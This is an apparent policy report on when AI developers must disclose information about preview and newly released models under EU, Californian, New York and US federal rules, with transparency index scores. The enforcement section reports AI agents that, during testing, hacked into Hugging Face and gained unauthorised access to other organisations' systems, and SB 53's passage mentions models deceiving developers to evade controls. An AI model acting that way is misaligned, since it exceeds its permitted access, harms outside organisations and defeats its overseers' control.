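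More than 100 people signed an open letter with similar aims, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. They would let companies redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

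On 18 September, the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. These ties seem to breach the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

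A test based on revenue would probably miss this conflict. Brundage and colleagues note that people in other industries often worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 1% of that. The stronger reason for doubt is that Accenture depends on Anthropic's product and may want to keep the relationship friendly.

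*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Its later disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism. But the disagreement was mild, and it doesn't show that METR has any authority Anthropic can't revoke.

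The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would not depend on developers' money. Brundage and colleagues similarly want a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of public companies in the United States.

In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, had founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote this kind of auditing. *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for pilot audits, though AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor. AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent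 AI safety audits*.

#### The December deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the underlying accord, signed in September, does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. A company could meet the deadline by signing a narrow contract with a firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

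## What does the law require before and at general availability?

The main disclosure duties in the European Union, California and New York don't depend on general availability. Duties under the EU's AI Act start with the first commercial supply of a model in Europe. Those under California's SB 53 start when a developer first makes a model available for outsiders to use, and New York's RAISE Act will apply the same rule from 1 January 2027. A separate Californian rule on training data applies only when a system becomes publicly available. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for examining models before release, but it has kept the terms secret.

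An invented example helps to compare these rules. A large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations, enough to pass every threshold in these laws. On 1 October 2026 it begins selling API access to 50 companies it has chosen, including a few in France, California and New York, and lets them build the model into their own products. The developer calls this a "preview" for six months, then declares the model generally available on 1 April 2027.

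### Telling a government and telling the public

Much of the information these laws require goes only to a government office, so a law can make a developer fairly open with regulators while leaving its public record almost empty. Officials can ask follow-up questions and fine a company that misleads them, and a developer can show them material it would never show a competitor. But the transparency index can't score a confidential file, and a novelist who wants to know whether her books are in the training data can't read one. Outsiders also can't tell whether the officials examined the file carefully.

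### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for a general-purpose model mostly begin when its developer places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), placing on the market is the first "making available" of the model in the EU. Making available is supplying the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. Neither definition requires a minimum number of customers or a finished product. The Commission's examples include a model's first appearance in an API, on a cloud service, or on a customer's own servers.

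On that reading, the developer in the example placed its model on the market on 1 October 2026, when the first French company got access, and the preview label made no difference. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, a developer would struggle to argue that six months of paid use in customers' products was not commercial supply.

| What the developer owes | Who receives it | When |
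|---|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | The public | On placing the model on the market |
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | For every model on the market, with updates |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Those businesses | For every model on the market, with updates |
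| Policy for complying with copyright law | The Act requires the policy but not its publication | Throughout the model's life |
| Notice that the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" | The Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Safety and Security Model Report, if the developer has signed the Code of Practice | The AI Office | By the time it places the model on the market |

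The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Of the documents in the table, the Act itself requires only the training summary to be public, a subject on which Amazon had disclosed nothing for Titan Text in 2023. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, a law firm's briefing, confirms that the summary for a new model is due as soon as the developer places it on the market. A developer selling a preview in Europe today therefore can't wait until general availability to publish the summary. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish theirs.

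The Model Report contains much of what a good system card does, including the developer's assessment of the model's risks and its reasons for thinking them acceptable. It comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The Code gives a developer up to 15 more business days to send the full report if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. The public may get much less, because signatories need to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

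#### Free trials and testing

A free trial would be harder to classify than the paid preview. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing only for AI systems, meaning applications built on models, so it is unclear what would count as such testing for a model supplied on its own.

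The Commission also wants its examples to be read in line with the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product law. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed the product on the market. If the 50 companies paid nothing and had agreed not to use the model in live operations, the developer could plausibly argue they were testing a pre-production unit. The Commission could answer that free supply also counts as placing a product on the market, and that the developer was trying to win future customers.

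#### Before the first customer

The Commission learns about the most powerful models well before customers do. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the figure in the example. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before the main training run. If the estimate passes the threshold, they are expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice must state the estimate and how the developer reached it, but the public has no right to see the notice.

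Other duties during development are uncertain because the Commission's guidelines are hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and expect developers of the most powerful models to assess risks continuously from then on. But the Act's definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

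Internal use raises the same problem. The Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes using it internally for work that is essential to serving customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only staff can use seems to fit if it decides which customers get refunds. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

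It is less clear how the law applies when an internal model writes code and trains its successor, the kind of work Charnock and colleagues describe. The developer could call this work research, but a regulator could reply that the company would have no product to sell without it. If the regulator were right, the developer would have to publish a training summary for a model the public had never heard of, which no other rule discussed here would require.

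#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU postponed part of the Act this year, but the delay applies to high-risk AI systems, which have separate rules (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

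The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays a press report that the Commission had separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including the training summary, which is the one document that the Act requires developers to publish.

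Outsiders can't see how well the developers complied. The European Commission has them submit documents through a confidential platform, and it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if these are not enough. This may get better answers from companies than a public dispute would, but it also means a developer could publish its summary months late and settle the matter without the public finding out.

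The first dispute about the limits of the Act concerns models that were still being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The OpenAI case concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

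According to Constantin, lawyers say that the Act's research exclusion covers such tests. The Commission's best reply is probably that its own guidelines require developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that future incidents may not be covered. Until a court rules on this, a developer with a dangerous research model can't be sure what the Act requires of it.

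### California

Since January 2026, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. No developer is known to have used that much computation for any model in the 2023 index, so the law would almost certainly not have covered Titan Text.

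The report can be short. It must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
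- what else it did to follow its own published safety framework

A system card that includes this information is enough. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The report need not mention bias, training data, data workers or energy. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still score badly on the transparency index.

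#### What counts as deployment

Deploying a model means making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". As in the EU, the law sets no minimum number of customers and does not mention previews. The developer in the example must publish its report by 1 October 2026 because its customers are using the model in their products.

However, the law exempts access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This clearly covers a contractor who helps train the model, or a group such as METR that tests it for danger. It probably also covers private previews like Microsoft's, which forbid live use. A developer in the position Amazon described in 2023 could therefore have a good legal reason to publish nothing yet, if its testers were only testing the model.

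It is unclear whether the exception applies when purposes are mixed. A bank might spend six months trying a model on real documents to decide whether to buy more access, while also getting useful work out of it. The developer collects both feedback and fees. SB 53 doesn't define "primary purpose" or specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts. A sensible regulator would look at what customers did with the model. If most of the 50 companies had put it into products by November, a contract calling them evaluators shouldn't help the developer much.

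This definition also affects how much credit Anthropic and OpenAI deserve for documenting their restricted releases. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in software, which goes beyond evaluating the model. Many of the organisations that tried GPT-5.6 probably also used it for more than evaluation. If training those models took more than 10²⁶ operations, as seems likely, SB 53 required a public report on the first day of each restricted release. The companies therefore probably had to publish something, although they chose to write long cards.

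A developer that keeps changing its preview must publish a new report for each "substantially modified version". The law largely lets the developer decide what counts as one, but the developer's safety framework must explain how it decides. In the example, the company might update the model every month and judge that no update was substantial. Customers could read its criteria, but they would find it hard to dispute that judgment without access to the changes.

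Developers may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The ban gives readers some reason to trust the report, although the state would need internal evidence to prove a claim false.

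#### Internal use and incidents

Use of a model by the developer's own staff does not count as deployment, so it does not require a public report on the model. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The office must restrict access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

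The public can read the developer's general framework, which must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews a model before using it "extensively internally". Readers can learn that a company has a procedure for such models, but not what the company found when it applied the procedure to a particular model. The quarterly duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a quarter could claim it had nothing to send. The state would then have to ask whether the company was breaking its own framework.

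Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Three of the law's four definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or the kind of catastrophe described above. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An accident like the Hugging Face break-in might not meet any of these definitions. From 2027 the state must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymised, aggregated information.

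#### A separate rule for training data

Another California law does depend on public availability. It requires a developer to post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use", according to an official summary carried by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters. Fifty hand-picked companies are probably not the public, so the developer in the example could wait until 1 April 2027 to post this documentation under California law. EU law would already require it to publish a training summary on 1 October 2026, which Californians could also read. The later Californian deadline would therefore matter mainly for models not sold in Europe.

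### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text takes most of its wording from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency report requirements as identical. The two laws also define "deploy" the same way, including the exception for evaluation.

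The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report when a developer deploys a "new" frontier model, but it has no special rule for previews that are already running when the RAISE Act takes effect. In the example, the developer gave its customers access in October 2026, three months before that date. When the model becomes generally available in April 2027, thousands of companies will get access for the first time. New York could call this a deployment, while the developer could say that the model was no longer new. The question matters little here, because the report that the developer had to publish for California would also satisfy New York.

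New York does differ from California in several ways that affect unreleased models:

| Subject | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that one occurred |
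| Filing before a large developer may develop or operate a model in the state | None | Statement of identity, ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The filing requirement is the only one in either state that a large developer must meet before developing a frontier model there. The filing contains little information about the model. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public will know which large developers are active in the state but not what they are building.

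A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and it can add reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, define when an evaluation becomes ordinary use. The office could also correct a small drafting error. The amended text exempts internal-risk summaries sent under section 1421 from public records requests, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to these summaries, as the legislature intended, though a journalist could challenge that reading.

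Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that cloud companies that only host other firms' models are not frontier developers under the Act. If such a company lists a finished model as a preview, it does not have to file a report with New York, and the preview label does not change the developer's obligations.

State penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. New York's civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large developers, so a smaller company could skip its short transparency report without facing a civil penalty.

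### The federal government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government use leading models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then test for dangerous abilities without relying on the developer's own account. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. As far as is publicly known, nothing in the arrangement requires the developer or the government to publish the test results.

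On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as licensing in practice. That description seems fair, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will not feel entirely free to decline a government request.

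Public documents do not make clear whether the 50-company preview counts as a "release". If it does, the government might expect access from early September 2026. If only general availability counts, the government might not expect access until March 2027, after customers had used the model for five months. The second reading would make little sense for a scheme concerned with security. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials care about limited releases too, though that is a guess from one case.

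Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. The government responded in September with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that "almost nothing is revealed" in them beyond the names of some officials involved. The two sides then reached an agreement about the records, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

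Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, told Marcus that secret criteria invite corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent. The government may have good reasons to hide the details of its tests, since a list of the hacking tasks it considers most dangerous could help an attacker. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the rules about which models qualify, when access begins, and what happens if a developer refuses. Publishing the rules would let companies prepare and let outsiders see whether officials treated competitors equally.

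### How different terms would change the answer

The developer could change its legal position by altering who gets the model and what they may do with it, but not by renaming the preview. The table leaves out the federal framework because its treatment of every version is unknown.

| Version of the example | European Union | California, and New York for releases from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access, use in products allowed | Training summary and documentation due at first access in the EU | Transparency report due at first access |
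| Paid access, contract allows evaluation only | Probably the same | Uncertain, depending on the primary purpose |
| Free access, contract allows evaluation only | Uncertain | Probably no public report |
| Paid access, no customers in the EU | Nothing due, unless a product built on the model reaches the EU | Transparency report due at first access |
| Access for the developer's own staff only | Uncertain, depending on the work | No public report on the model, but confidential risk summaries |

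Customers under an "evaluation only" contract can't put the model into their products, so they will pay less for it and learn less about how it performs. A developer that mainly wants revenue from its preview would surely lose less money by publishing a short transparency report than by using such a contract to avoid publishing one. A developer is most likely to use the exception if it wants feedback and would have to report something embarrassing.

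A developer can refuse European customers and still have its model count as on the EU market. Suppose that one of the 50 companies is a Texas software firm that builds the model into an accounting program and sells the program in Spain. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and its developer must provide the documents, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. If it has, and the firm sells in Spain anyway, the Commission considers the firm the model's provider, and the firm must document training it had no part in. Anyone joining a private preview should therefore check the contract for such an exclusion.

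The developer's legal duties change little when the model becomes generally available on 1 April 2027. The Commission treats the preview and the finished version as one model, so the developer must keep its existing EU documents up to date but doesn't have to write new ones. California requires a new transparency report only if the developer has substantially modified the model. The only clearly new duty comes from California's rule on training data, which applies because ordinary Californians can now use the model.

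## What should a developer have disclosed by the day of general availability?

By the day of general availability, a developer should have published almost everything outsiders could reasonably ask about its model, except figures that take months of ordinary use to collect. That means how it made the model, how the finished version performed in tests, who else tested it, and what has changed since the preview. Nearly all of these facts exist before that day, and the law already requires developers to disclose some of them.

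No published standard contains exactly this rule. The most relevant ones serve other purposes, such as comparing companies or improving reports on dangerous abilities, and do not use general availability as a deadline. But they cover most of what a developer should disclose, and a reader can work out a sensible date for disclosing each fact by asking when it first exists.

### What the main standards cover

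The 2025 edition of the transparency index, by Wan and colleagues, is the most detailed source. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2024. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, by Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), describes separate recommendations on corporate disclosure that the nonprofit drafted in 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents.

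| Standard | Subject | When disclosure is due | Does it apply to a preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 index | 100 questions about a company and its flagship model | At release for two sets of test results; otherwise by the time of scoring | Unclear, because "release" has no definition |
| Partnership on AI's guidance | Good practice for each type of release | Before deployment for ingredients and tests; periodically afterwards for use and violations | Yes, unless outsiders are only testing the model |
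| Partnership on AI's 2026 draft | A company's risks, opportunities and impacts from AI | In regular financial, sustainability and other public reports | No, because it covers companies, not model releases |
| STREAM | How a developer reports chemical and biological tests | In the model's card or report | Yes, if the developer publishes a card for the preview |

Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index for 2025. They kept only 9 of the original 100 indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones, on subjects such as data generated by other models. They also made some points harder to earn. For example, a developer must now list the abilities it trained for late in development, because the researchers no longer think it useful to learn that a language model can generate text.

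Partnership on AI varies its advice by type of release. Its "restricted API and hosted access" category covers any model that customers can use but not download, including most generally available models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a developer deploys a frontier model this way, Partnership on AI says it should publish a "key ingredient list", which can include computing power, number of parameters, architecture and the approach to training data. The developer should also publish its test methods and results, the model's known limits, and the environmental and labour impacts of making it.

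Partnership on AI recommends much less for "closed development", where only staff and a few outside testers can use the model. It leaves out the key ingredient list, outside evaluation and everything that follows deployment. Titan Text in private preview arguably belonged in this category, so the guidance gives Amazon's 2023 objection some support. But even closed developers should report their environmental impacts, on which Amazon had published nothing.

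Partnership on AI's categories fit badly with a staged release. It tells developers to follow the advice for their current stage and check it again as their plans progress. But the checklist for the closed stage doesn't mention the "pre-systems card", a plan for training data and safety tests that developers releasing through an API should write before research begins. A developer that moved from closed testing to an API would therefore learn about the card only after it should have been written.

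Allison-Hope and Wallace say the 2026 draft is meant to help companies decide what to include about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports, so it has little to do with launch day. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is one of Allison-Hope's clients.) Their more general advice is still useful, though, because they want companies to publish on a predictable schedule, so that readers have the information when they make their decisions. A business chooses a model at or before general availability, so a report that comes out the following spring would not help it choose.

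STREAM covers the fewest subjects, but in the most depth. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Among other things, they want a developer to state:

- the exact version of the model it tested, and which safeguards were on
- what result would have shown that the model was dangerous, or that it wasn't
- how human experts did on the same test, or why no comparison was possible
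- how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment
- any notable disagreement about what the results meant

The item on testing time would be especially useful for models released in a hurry, since readers of a model card seldom learn how long the developer's own staff had to test the model. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a poor test could still score perfectly if the developer reported it well.

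### The 2025 indicators on release

Seven of the 2025 indicators relate most directly to how a developer releases a model. The conditions below come partly from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which contains the index's scoring of Claude 4 and the full standard for each point.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities evaluation | Measured results for several abilities, published at release | 12 |
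| Risks evaluation | Measured results for most of the risks the developer lists, published at release | 4 |
| Pre-deployment risk evaluation | Names of outside evaluators, the terms of their work and any payment | 2 |
| Release stages | A clear list of the stages | 7 |
| Risk thresholds | The levels of risk at which the developer would hold a model back, test it further or release it normally | 7 |
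| Versioning protocol | A published system for naming and retiring versions | At most 7 |
| Change log | A published record of changes | 13 |

Wan and colleagues do not say how many companies earned the point for outside evaluators, but their scores for the group of risk indicators imply that only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, did. Anthropic missed it despite naming Apollo Research, the British and American government institutes, and several others. Stanford CRFM also wanted to know the terms the evaluators worked under, including whether Anthropic could control what they published. This was reasonable, because readers of a favourable report should know whether the developer could have vetoed it.

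Google was not among the four companies that earned a point for risk evaluation, possibly because the results from frontier safety tests of its flagship, Gemini 2.5, came late. But the indicator also requires figures for most of the risks a developer lists, so Google might not have earned the point even if it had published its first card on time.

The indicator on release stages is too easy to satisfy. Anthropic earned the point by describing internal testing, early access for selected customers and then a full release, without giving dates. Stanford CRFM's sample answer includes how long the first two stages lasted. With dates, a reader could work out how long outsiders had used a model before its documentation appeared.

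Another indicator requires developers to disclose how many users have special access, including early access, and only Amazon and IBM met it. Anthropic objected that the number of early customers doesn't show how responsibly a company behaves, and it is right that a small number isn't better than a large one. But the number shows how widely a model was used before launch, which affects how urgently the public needed its documents.

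### A schedule of disclosures

The schedule below sorts 16 disclosures by when the facts exist. "First outside use" means the day the first customer gets access, even in a private preview. The last column gives the closest matching result from the 2025 index. A dash means the index has no such indicator or Wan and colleagues give no total.

| Disclosure | When the facts exist | Latest sensible date | Disclosed in 2025 (of 13) |
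|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and size of the training data | End of training | First outside use | 5 (size only) |
| Computing power | End of training | First outside use | 2 |
| Energy and water | End of training | First outside use | 2 |
| Data workers' pay and conditions | End of training | First outside use | – |
| Risk thresholds | Before testing | First outside use | 7 |
| Tests of abilities | First outside use | First outside use | 12 |
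| Tests of risks | First outside use | First outside use | 4 |
| Overlap between training and test data | First outside use | First outside use | 0 |
| Outside evaluators and their terms | First outside use | First outside use | 2 |
| Known risks and limits | First outside use | First outside use | 9 (risks considered) |
| Terms of use | First outside use | First outside use | 13 |
| Test results for the final version | General availability | General availability | – |
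| Changes since the preview | General availability | General availability | 13 (any change log) |
| Main distribution channels | General availability | General availability | 9 |
| Amount of use | Some months later | Some months later | 0 |
| Incidents and wider effects | Some months later | Some months later, but sooner for serious incidents | – |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Amazon would presumably move those in the first four rows to general availability, and Partnership on AI would not require most of those disclosures while outsiders are only testing the model. That exemption makes sense for a model only staff can use, since the public may not know it exists, but it is less convincing once a company has announced the model and begun recruiting customers.

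Developers have more reason to delay publishing test results than any other disclosure. If a private preview is only for testing and the developer is still training the model, the developer can reasonably wait to publish results until customers begin to rely on the model or anyone can try it. Otherwise, it should publish the results it has, with the model version and date. At general availability, it would then need to repeat only the tests that later changes could have affected.

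Developers should set risk thresholds before testing, because a developer that writes them afterwards can fit them to its results. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want developers to state what would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. A developer may have good reasons to revise its thresholds, but it should disclose that it did.

Disclosing distribution channels is a minor difficulty. On launch day, a developer knows where it is selling the model but not which channels will matter most, and Google told the index's researchers that measuring this is complex. A developer could list the channels at launch and rank them later.

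Wan and colleagues do not make the same allowance for time. Their twelve indicators on use and impact apply to a flagship model however recently it was released. A developer can answer a few on the first day, such as which of its own products contain the model, but it can't yet know how many people use the model each month or in which countries. A perfect score is therefore an unreasonable target for launch day, even for a completely open company.

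The wait of some months applies to totals and trends. A developer should disclose a serious incident at any stage, as soon as it can do so safely, because other people may need to protect themselves.

### Reasons for withholding information

#### Trade secrets

In the 2025 index, Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 indicators by saying that the information was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, arguing that a competitor could work out its methods by combining figures for computing power, parameters, architecture and training data.

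That argument is strongest for detailed architecture, which could save a competitor months of research. It is weaker for computing power, because the index requires a figure rounded to only one significant digit, and the research group Epoch AI already publishes estimates for many models. A rough official figure would give competitors little new information, and the public would no longer have to guess.

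Energy use raises the same issue because it depends closely on computing power. Stanford CRFM's sample answer for energy divides the amount of computation by a standard figure for chip efficiency. A competitor could reverse the calculation, so a company that considers its computing power secret has the same reason to withhold its energy use. It could instead publish a range, which would let readers compare the model's energy use with a town's electricity use without revealing much about its training.

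IBM earned every upstream point in 2025 and evidently considered the commercial risk acceptable. It even disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But the model was small, and IBM probably had less to lose than a company with the world's most capable model. Full disclosure is therefore possible, though it could carry more commercial risk for Google.

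#### Security

Google also warned that attackers who knew its data sources could plant harmful material in them. Disclosure after training can't help anyone poison that model, but the developer may train its next model on the same sources. The 2025 indicators limit the danger by covering only the five largest sources of each kind. A developer could also withhold the dates and methods of its data collection.

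Developers are sometimes right to keep details of dangerous-capability tests secret. Anthropic keeps some tests private because the questions could create safety risks, or because later models might learn the answers in training. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

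Companies sometimes reveal more about security than you would expect from their objections. Eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosing this much detail weakens security little, if at all.

#### Copyright

Disclosing training data can expose a developer to lawsuits. Wan and colleagues list copyright litigation among the reasons for secrecy, and they note that Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. With that much money at risk, a company's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible.

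This explains the silence but hardly justifies it to an author whose books the company used. The author has a strong claim to know if the company had no right to use them, and disclosure should do the company much less harm if it did. The better objection is that voluntary disclosure is unfair, because a developer that reveals its sources might face lawsuits that more secretive competitors avoid. A legal duty on all developers, like the EU's training summary, deals with that problem better than a voluntary index can.

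#### Cost

Documentation takes staff time, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules. But the workload seems manageable. Companies that wrote their own submissions for the 2025 index had four weeks, with up to two more on request. STREAM comes with a three-page template. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which later compared three companies' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national institutes. Those developers have therefore already done much of the work of documenting their tests.

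Company size does not predict openness well. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, scored 72 and 66 in 2025, well above Google, Amazon and Meta. Developers have a better excuse for missing the indicators that require them to release code and prompts so that outsiders can repeat every test, because preparing code for others to use takes work.

A developer may not have all the facts. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues generally award the point if the company explains what it lacks and names whoever has the information. They usually also award it when a contract forbids disclosure, if the company is clear about the contract. There is no standard way to measure environmental impact, as Google complains, but a developer can state its method along with its figure.

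### How much developers disclosed in 2025

The 13 companies in the 2025 index scored 40.69 on average. IBM's 95 was the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14.

| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| Writer | 72 | Meta | 31 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Mistral | 18 |
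| Google | 41 | Midjourney | 14 |
| Amazon | 39 | xAI | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | | |

Developers scored lowest on upstream facts, which exist earliest. They earned 27% of the upstream points on average, compared with 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. Within the upstream group, they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data, such as size and languages, and 26% for computing power and its environmental impact. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 upstream points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most three.

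Timing doesn't easily explain this pattern. If companies withheld information mainly because it wasn't ready, they would disclose the most about training, which is over, and the least about use, which has barely begun. They earned only 25% of the points for use, as timing would predict, but 69% for release practices such as terms of use and change logs, which customers need and which are rarely embarrassing to disclose.

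Amazon's results fit this pattern. Its flagship in 2025 was Nova Premier, a successor to the Titan models. Amazon earned 6 of the 8 points for release practices, but none of the 5 for data properties and only 1 of the 9 for computing power and environmental impact. Two years after Amazon called a rating of Titan Text premature, it was still withholding much of the same kind of information about Nova Premier.

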